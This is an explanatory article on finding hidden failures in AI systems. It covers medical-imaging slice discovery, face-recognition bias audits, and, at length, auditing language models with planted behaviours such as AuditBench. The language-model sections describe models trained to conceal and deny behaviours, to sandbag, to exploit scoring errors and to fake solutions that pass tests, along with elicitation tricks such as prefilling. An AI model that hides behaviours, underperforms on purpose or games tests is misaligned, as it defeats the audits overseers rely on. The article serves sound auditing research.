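The researchers also clustered the test images using the model's final-layer activations, which makes this a white-box method. Among images of collapsed lungs, 84% of those in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. The activations evidently separated images with drains, or something that usually accompanies drains, from the rest. The method helped little on MURA, where hardware appeared in 26% of the low-error cluster and 29% of the high-error one, and degenerative disease in 8% and 12%. This fits the results of the Domino benchmark, where activations were most useful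 for failures involving a misleading correlation. The researchers already knew about the drains, so it is unclear whether someone without that knowledge would have spotted the difference by looking at the two clusters.

Guidance now encourages developers to plan for subtypes before testing. In *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) advise developers to define which images a product is meant for, then collect every suitable case that laboratories in several countries see over a long enough period, such as a year. They list things that can vary, including patients' ethnicity, folded tissue, air bubbles and pen marks on the slide. Collecting every case can bring in subtypes that nobody listed, but someone must still notice and label them before anyone can measure their error rates.

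### Testing products from the outside

Outsiders can also find failures in products whose internals they cannot see. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces in photos as male or female. The companies did not disclose their training data, and only IBM's product gave a confidence score with its answer.

The main obstacle was the lack of suitable photographs. In IJB-A, a benchmark that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the skin-colour range. A dermatologist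 assigned each person to one of six standard skin types, which the researchers combined into "lighter" and "darker". Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the new test set.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

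The mix of people in the test set affected the overall error rates. Microsoft's would have been about 2% instead of 6.3% if the new test set had contained the four groups in the same proportions as IJB-A. The researchers also needed to combine skin type with sex. Face++ made fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so darker skin alone did not explain its errors.

Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else, which makes photo quality an unlikely explanation. The products might have responded to skin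 colour itself, or to face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in their training data, but tests on unedited portraits could not determine which.

*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

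The contrast suggests that public criticism sped up the improvements, but without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell how fast their products were already improving. The retest also used the same portraits as the original audit. Companies can tune their products to a public test set, so new portraits would have given stronger evidence that the products had improved in general.

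### Police face searches in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests of UK police systems concern a different task, identifying a person. Police submit a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and software searches about 19 million custody photographs for the same face. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), tested the software using photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for each person in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, to which it added a picture of that person for only some searches. The operator can set a threshold so that the software returns only faces that are similar enough to the submitted one. In the table, a false match means that the software returned a face when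 the person was not in the database.

| Ethnicity of the person searched for | False matches, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the false-match rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The figure for women is less precise than one would expect from the number of searches, because it comes from repeated photographs of only 60 people. At the higher threshold there were no false matches, but the software missed about 8% of the people who were in the database, and 13% of the Black people among them. The threshold therefore affects both how many errors the software makes and whom they affect. A false match mainly endangers someone in the database who resembles the person in the photograph, while a missed match may let a suspect go unidentified.

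The Home Office reports that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting the police used. That setting must have been less strict than 0.9, because at 0.9 the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

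Outsiders cannot submit photographs to the police database, as they could to the products in *Gender Shades*, so they depend on officials to test it and publish the results. Even the data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

An audit also applies only to the version the auditor tested. The software's maker told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which showed no significant differences between groups at some settings in the laboratory's tests. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports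 a separate test, which found no significant differences at two of three thresholds. Finding no significant difference does not establish that performance is equal, especially when errors are rare.

The Home Office says trained staff must check every match and officers must look for other evidence before acting, but police inspectors found in November 2026 that this did not always happen. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence. The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. *Gender Shades* audited a different task, so these findings cannot show whether the gaps it measured have closed, but they do show that demographic gaps remain a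 practical problem in face recognition.

### COVID-19 models at other hospitals

Developers can't detect some of a model's failures using only the data they hold. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the models had learned something other than signs of the disease. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so a developer might take all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A model could then get nearly every answer right by recognising which collection an image came from.

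To test this, the researchers trained models in the same way as the published ones. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they audited hundreds of slight variations on a design typical of dozens of studies. They tested the models on held-out images from the original collection and on images from elsewhere, which stood in for new hospitals. The models did well on the held-out images, but according to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, their accuracy fell by half on the outside images. Models trained on images from a single region also did worse elsewhere, although many researchers had expected such data to be safer.

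As with the tagged hand X-rays, searching the original held-out images for failing slices would have found little. The black-box test on outside images revealed the failure because the shortcut no longer worked there, but it did not identify the shortcut.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause using heatmaps, which often highlighted the diaphragm, the corners of the image or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, either alongside the lungs or instead of them. They also used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Such a network can redraw an X-ray from one class so that it resembles the other, and the parts that change are possible shortcuts.

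These techniques gave weaker evidence than the outside test. Heatmaps can highlight a marker that a model ignores, as the experiments with planted tags showed, and an image generator may change details that differ between the collections but do not affect the classifier. The heatmaps were still more useful here than they would be in an open-ended search, because the researchers already had strong evidence of a shortcut and some of the suspected cues were easy to see. Janizek warned that a model might look sound on a handful of X-rays and that the problems became clear only across many images.

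The harm was probably limited. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, because hospitals usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

### Automatic searches in medical images

The chest X-ray classifier that missed untreated collapsed lungs may also perform poorly on other subtypes of cases without any radiologist having noticed. Newer studies that automate the search for such weaknesses lack a complete list of real failures, and they deal with this in different ways.

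In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) again tested on planted failures. They extended Domino to group X-rays by the radiologist's written report and the scan's technical record as well as by the image. The method needs only the classifier's outputs. To test it, they trained small classifiers with three kinds of fault and scored the discovered slices by Precision@10, as in the earlier benchmarks. The baseline is the share of planted cases among all misclassified images, without any grouping.

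| Information used | Misleading correlation with medical devices | Too few side views in training | Wrong labels on frontal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Scan record only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and scan record | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Image, report and scan record | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Baseline | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The scan record worked best for side views because it includes the angle of the X-ray. It did badly on wrong labels, where more than half of the runs produced no usable slice. Adding more information didn't reliably help, so an auditor who doesn't know the type of failure can't tell in advance which combination of information to use.

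The program also listed words that were more common in the reports and records of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. For the device failure, these included "tube" and "line", which point directly to the cause. For the mislabelled frontal views, the word was "portable", which a reader could interpret only by knowing that portable machines usually take frontal X-rays.

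Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, also tested their method on planted failures, and it found subgroups that matched a hidden hospital tag. They then applied it to chest X-rays and skin photographs without planted failures. Since they had no list of true failures there, they checked whether the discovered subgroups had larger accuracy gaps than groups based on recorded attributes such as age and sex. They used a version of Domino that ignores the correct answers when forming groups, so a hospital could sort new images before confirming the diagnoses, though it would still need those diagnoses to calculate each group's accuracy.

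In a model that detected enlarged hearts, the method consistently found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most subgroups were at around 90%. None of the 20 recorded attributes identified a group with accuracy that low. A skin-lesion model correctly classified only 5% of one subgroup of 738 lesions. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so at least 680 of the errors must have been false alarms rather than missed cancers.

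The comparison with recorded attributes is biased towards the discovered subgroups. The method groups images partly by the model's prediction, so it tends to group together lesions that the model called malignant. When cancer is rare, most of those will be false alarms even if they have nothing else in common. Splitting patients by sex doesn't have this advantage. Dividing images into 15 subgroups also gives more chances of an extreme result than dividing them into two. The larger gaps are a reason to inspect these subgroups, but not proof that the method found distinct types of patient or image. The skin subgroups did match visible features such as lesion colour and size, but the chest X-ray subgroups did not match any recorded attribute well, so a radiologist would have to work out what their members shared.

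Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, keep the named attributes and estimate them from the image when a hospital has not recorded them. Their method, CAPRA, has three main steps:

1. Train separate models to predict attributes such as age group, sex or image quality from each image.
2. Correct those predictions using a small set of images with recorded attributes.
3. Compare the diagnostic model's results across the predicted groups, giving most weight to attributes that the predictors judge reliably and that show large gaps.

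The correction in the second step is

*q* = (1 − λ) × *p* + λ × *C*,

where *p* is the predictor's probability for an attribute, after a standard adjustment for overconfidence. *C* is how often images with the same prediction really had that attribute in the small set, and λ sets the balance. Suppose a predictor is 90% sure that an eye photograph is of poor quality, but only 60% of the photographs it called poor really were. With λ = 0.5, CAPRA would use a probability of 75%.

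Li and colleagues compared CAPRA's groups with the recorded ones for the attribute most closely linked to failure in each dataset.

| Images | Agreement with recorded groups | Gap between recorded groups (points) | Gap between CAPRA's groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 83.3% | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| Skin lesions | 81.7% | 33.4 | 10.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 70.5% | 6.3 | 22.5 |

The agreement is fairly high, but the gap measured with CAPRA's groups was much too large in two datasets and too small in the third. Putting images in the wrong group can make a real gap look smaller, and it can create a false one if the misplaced images are also hard to diagnose. A hospital could use CAPRA to decide which attribute to investigate, but it should record that attribute for a sample of patients before relying on the size of the gap.

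ExMap, a method that clusters heatmaps of a model's answers, agreed with the recorded groups better than CAPRA did on chest X-rays (84.2%) but much worse on eye photographs (37.4%) and skin lesions (27.8%). CAPRA had an advantage because it had learned from examples with recorded attributes. This also limits what it can find, so it could have exposed the problem with untreated collapsed lungs only if someone had included chest drains among the attributes.

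## Language models with planted behaviours: which tools find them

A language model can behave badly without giving any answer that is clearly wrong. For example, a model's answers on foreign policy might slightly favour one country's interests. Each answer may sound reasonable alone, there is no answer key to check it against, and the model may reply that it has no bias when asked. An auditor who finds nothing therefore cannot tell whether the model has no hidden behaviour or the tools failed to detect it.

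Researchers get round this by training models to have a hidden behaviour and then testing which tools reveal it. They know the right answer for these models (often called model organisms), just as they did for the mislabelled photographs in the slice discovery benchmarks. The auditor is usually an investigator agent, a language model that uses tools to examine another model and report what it finds. A person can audit each model only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh hundreds of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an early agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

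### How AuditBench plants and conceals a behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared black-box and white-box tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, a version may criticise AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation, or give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Another behaviour is faking solutions to impossible programming problems with code that just returns the answers the tests expect.

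The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators had observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. During the tests, they told every model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers used one program to elicit admissions and another to rewrite those replies without them. They trained half of the models on the rewritten replies alone. They trained the rest on the original admissions as well, marked as bad examples, and this stronger concealment training made those models admit the behaviour less often. Each behaviour was planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, giving four models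 per behaviour.

### Tools that work from the outside

The basic black-box tool is chat. The agent can send messages, add instructions and hold long conversations to look for kinds of input that bring out odd behaviour. A program called Petri does this more systematically by turning 106 prewritten scenarios into conversations with the model. The agent can then read the 50 most worrying conversations.

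Three other black-box techniques depend on unusual ways of getting text out of the model:

- **Prefilling:** the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it.
- **User sampling:** the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Concealment training mostly concerns the assistant's replies, so it may have less effect on what the model writes as a user.
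- **Text completion:** the model continues a piece of raw text, with no conversation around it.

An ordinary chat service may not allow these techniques, but none of them requires access to the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues also built a version of each in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, runs them all and returns the results to the agent.

### Tools that read or change activations

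A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose the next one, it multiplies its final activations by a matrix *W* that gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations *h* of an earlier layer:

probabilities = softmax(*W* × *h*)

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a word ranks high at an intermediate layer but never appears in the reply, the model may represent something it doesn't state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) gives hand-picked examples in which a model denied knowing the user's gender while its intermediate layers strongly indicated "female".

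A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction that researchers try to label by examining the text that activates it, and each *a* is the strength of that feature for the current input. Most strengths are zero, but a short passage can still activate hundreds of features. Cywiński and colleagues therefore rank them by average strength multiplied by log(1/density), where density is the share of all text in which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average strength of 2 that is active in one token out of 1,000 scores 13.8, while one with an average strength of 5 that is active in half of all tokens scores 3.5.

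Steering vectors change the activations instead of reading them. To make an "honesty" vector, the auditor subtracts the activations for a dishonest reply from those for an honest one. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should push it towards honesty. The agent in AuditBench receives the normal and steered replies side by side. A second vector pushes the model towards the kind of reply that prefilling produces.

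An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train one on about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and exercises in guessing nearby text. The auditor writes a question with placeholder tokens in it, and the program adds the other model's activations *v* at those positions after scaling them to match the oracle's own activations *h*:

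*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here ‖*h*‖ and ‖*v*‖ are the lengths of the two lists of activations, treated as vectors. The auditor can then ask in plain English what the model is trying to do. The answer is easier to read than a list of tokens, but it comes from another language model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

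### What the agent found in AuditBench

The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, worked on a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the guesses described that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 set-ups, either chat alone or chat plus one of 12 tools, and ran each 16 times on every model, for 896 runs per set-up.

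| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The results for white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents, with the weaker concealment training, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. For models trained on conversations, with the same concealment training, the rate was about 34% with or without a white-box tool. When models had the stronger concealment training, white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained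 ones.

Each of these four groups contains 14 models, so white-box tools gave an average uplift of about zero across the whole benchmark. Honesty steering lowered this average considerably. The other four white-box tools must have improved on chat by about three points on average, still far below the 16 to 23 points for the tools with a helper model.

Text completion, the best tool, also succeeded mainly on one kind of model. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and in 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may produce similar text when asked to continue a document. Most real models with an unwanted behaviour probably have no such documents in their training data, so text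 completion may succeed less than 58% of the time on them. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

These results give little support for testing a model on different kinds of input, the approach closest to slice discovery. Petri tests models this way, and the agent did slightly worse with it than with chat alone. The helper models also varied the inputs, but always together with an unusual way of sampling text, so the effect of variety alone is unknown. Petri's scenarios were also a poor match for the test, since many involved opportunities for serious sabotage and few resembled the 14 planted behaviours. The agent did better with Petri on some behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 with chat alone. It did worse on withholding information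 that could help users harm animals, which it found in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone.

The scoring was also generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would have to work out which of them was true. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results don't show how often an agent would flag a benign model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

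### Why useful output often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the tools' output separately from the agent's guesses and found that tools often produced relevant evidence that did not lead the agent to the answer.

The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. This helps explain why the same techniques worked much better with a helper model, which generated dozens of varied prompts without relying on the agent to think of them.

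Tools could also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent tested the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used some tests to check ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, Petri lowered the agent's score by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

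The agent sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis even when its evidence was accurate. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check whether the model was copying the expected answers. It made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, but the agent mistook this for excessive agreement with the user.

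The sparse autoencoder helped when its features pointed to a topic that the agent could easily raise in chat. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, which had features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that used a helper model. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. With user sampling and a helper model, the agent found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic when it wrote as a user.

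A better agent might learn more from the same evidence, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available. But the gap also appears outside this benchmark. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that activation oracles and similar tools have not given investigator agents clear gains.

### Secrets that an auditor knows to ask about

White-box tools have done better when the auditor already knows what kind of thing to look for. Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The first gives hints about a secret word. The second follows instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The third tailors its advice to the user's gender. A small language model then tried to guess the secret. It was told, for example, that there was a secret word, but not which word.

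On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders raised the guesser's success rate in most cases. They gave almost no benefit when applied to the original model, before it had learned a secret. This is good evidence that the tools were detecting the secret itself.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, black-box techniques did best. Prefilling and user sampling revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools helped less, probably because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little for the tools to read. Almost no technique revealed the secret word with direct questions, although prefilling did better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

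Karvonen and colleagues later tested activation oracles on the same three kinds of secret. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and scored 59% against 52% on the encoded instructions. It matched or beat the best black-box technique on two of the three kinds. Oracles may have looked better here than in AuditBench because the auditor's question specified what to look for, whereas an agent in AuditBench had to find a behaviour that could have been almost anything.

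A newer tool also recovers secret words. Anthropic (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which pair one model that describes activations in words with another that reconstructs the activations from the description. The two train together, so a description scores well only if it preserves information about the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to 12 models with the secret words "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions contained the right word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, so the right word did not appear simply because it is common. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), developers commonly use these tools in audits before release.

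In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of four human teams found the aim, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The teams used sparse autoencoders along with several other techniques, so the result doesn't show how much inspecting the model's internals helped. A team that can search a model's training data may find traces of a planted aim without looking inside the network. Measuring the value of access to the weights requires comparing teams that differ only in that access.

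In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team examined ten models for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, and could not detect it reliably. Some white-box techniques looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The paper describes these later results as weak evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

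### One behaviour, seven ways to plant it

A footnote in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes a problem that affects all of these experiments. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model almost entirely on examples related to the secret. This left such strong traces in the activations that white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word, so the team retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated text as relevant text.

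Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models with about a billion weights. One model believes false facts about baking cakes, one favours Italian dishes, and one brings up submarines whenever the subject is military. The researchers used seven training methods:

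- Training on conversations, on documents, or on pairs of better and worse answers. They did each of these with and without unrelated text, which makes six methods.
- Adding the behaviour to the answer pairs that the model's developer had used in its original training, and repeating that stage. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

The researchers adjusted the amount of training so that, within each family, the models showed the behaviour about equally often when a prompt called for it. Most were within six percentage points of the model in their family made by repeating the developer's training stage. A stronger behaviour may be easier to find whatever the training method. AuditBench doesn't control for this, so the strength of the behaviour could explain part of the difference between its document-trained and conversation-trained models.

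Even with this control, the 61 models differed greatly in how easily white-box tools could identify the behaviour, and no training method consistently produced the most readable models. The more realistic seventh method often produced the least readable ones. Adding unrelated text, Cywiński and colleagues' remedy, had no reliable effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

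The researchers then trained new models to imitate the first models' replies. These "students" showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it only 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. For students of models trained on pairs of answers, the rate was 5.6%. This may be because the original training examples are written in an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, while the students were trained only on their teachers' normal writing.

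A white-box tool's high score on one set of planted-behaviour models may therefore depend more on how the models were trained than on how good the tool is. The study is weaker evidence about real failures, because its models were very small and its behaviours harmless. It also did not test whether the success of prefilling or user sampling depends as much on training method. AuditBench suggests that it might, because text completion performed unevenly there.

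The best white-box results in the study came from comparing a model's activations with those of the model it came from, which an outside auditor often doesn't have. This kind of comparison also had an advantage in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where an established method based on activation differences did better on average than activation oracles and natural language autoencoders on models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. But an auditor who has both models can also compare their outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model that compared two models' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

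### Side effects of planting

Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models continued past the end of their own reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost always in models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was a mistake in the training data, so they corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

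Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that researchers should routinely check for such damage. They examined 80 models from Pando, a collection of models whose yes-or-no answers follow a hidden rule. The models kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning, which measures how hard it is to tell a model's written reasoning from the original's. Retraining them on pairs of answers recovered much of the loss. The logit lens became more useful on the models whose general abilities improved most.

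Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from the *Lottery* study. The better a model did on a test of general knowledge, the better the logit lens revealed its behaviour (a correlation of 0.76). These correlations don't prove that the damage made the models harder to read. More realistic training in the *Lottery* study often made behaviours harder to find, while Wang and colleagues found that models closer to the original could be easier to read with the logit lens. Unrealistic models could therefore make a white-box tool look either better or worse than it is.

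Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions. One made the model more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, one led it to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and one led it to choose low doses for Asian patients. To check that the model had learned a bias, they used pairs of questions that differed only in whether the relevant trait was present. These counterfactual edits test the model on particular kinds of input, as slice-based methods do. The check works because the researchers knew which trait to change.

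An investigator agent then tried to identify the bias in 163 such models, starting from ten biased answers. It did best on race and worst on age. All three white-box tools tested improved its results on race, but honesty steering worsened its results on age. Without white-box tools, the agent did much better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the patient's trait (a correlation of 0.79). For those models, reading the reasoning may be enough. White-box tools would be most valuable where the reasoning leaves the bias out, but the results for age give little reason to expect them to work well there.

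### Retraining a model to expose its behaviour

Some newer tools use the model's weights but don't require anyone to interpret its activations. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on hundreds of models with known behaviours. If an auditor adds the adapter to a new model based on the same original, the model tends to describe its own behaviour when asked. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool that Sheshadri and colleagues had tested.

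Those figures come from AuditBench before its training data was corrected. Text completion with a helper model has since reached 58.0%, so it is unclear whether the adapter is still ahead. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved this kind of training by averaging the weights of pairs of models to create extra examples. This raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

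Self-descriptions can also be false or incomplete. With the adapter, two models that sandbagged reported doing so in 33.0% of replies, but similar models that did not sandbag also reported it in 15.8% of replies. A reconstruction of the model from the game by Marks and colleagues revealed 16 of 52 planted habits with the adapter, compared with two without it, but never revealed the aim behind them.

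Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use how easily a model learns a behaviour as a sign that the behaviour is already there. They train the model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights to change. They then calculate

*R* = (score after limited training) / (score after full training),

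where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A model that already has a hidden tendency should need fewer changes to show it openly, so its *R* should be higher.

The researchers first tested the new method on models that misbehaved only when told in their instructions that nobody would review their replies. Ten black-box attacks, including five forms of prefilling, failed to distinguish these models from normal ones, but limited training succeeded. Prefilling had worked very well on two kinds of secret in experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, so its success evidently depends on what the model is hiding. The new method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from their original model, although the researchers had chosen these seven because they clearly showed the planted behaviour.

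Kane and colleagues then tested for behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. These results agree with the search, and the method did not require knowing which prompts trigger the false claims. An auditor must still suspect a particular behaviour before using the method, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

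## Experiments on predicting a language model's behaviour

An agent in AuditBench succeeded if it could describe the planted behaviour, but a correct description can still be too vague to act on. An auditor might report that a model approves risky requests when nobody is watching, yet be unable to predict whether it would approve a particular request. A stricter test of a diagnosis is to use it to predict the model's outputs on inputs nobody has tried.

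*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the predictor gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor also gets the output, and predicts how the model would respond to a changed version of the input. A good score doesn't prove that the explanation helped, because the predictor may have worked out the answer from the input alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanations they receive. Two experiments from 2026 therefore compare predictions made with each tool to predictions made without it.

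### Ten examples of a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input describes a case using ten named fields, and each rule is a decision tree that depends on one to four of them.

In one scenario, the model decides whether a request to an AI system violates policy. The fields include the level of oversight, whether logging is on, the estimated risk and the user's trust score. Under the paper's example rule, the model answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70. The other seven fields do not affect its answer.

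The researchers varied what the models learned to say about their decisions:

- **Faithful explanation:** the model gives its answer and the real reasons, such as "yes, because oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70".
- **Misleading explanation:** the model gives the same answer but cites fields that the rule ignores. It might say that the user is unauthorized, the request is complex and the trust score is below 50.
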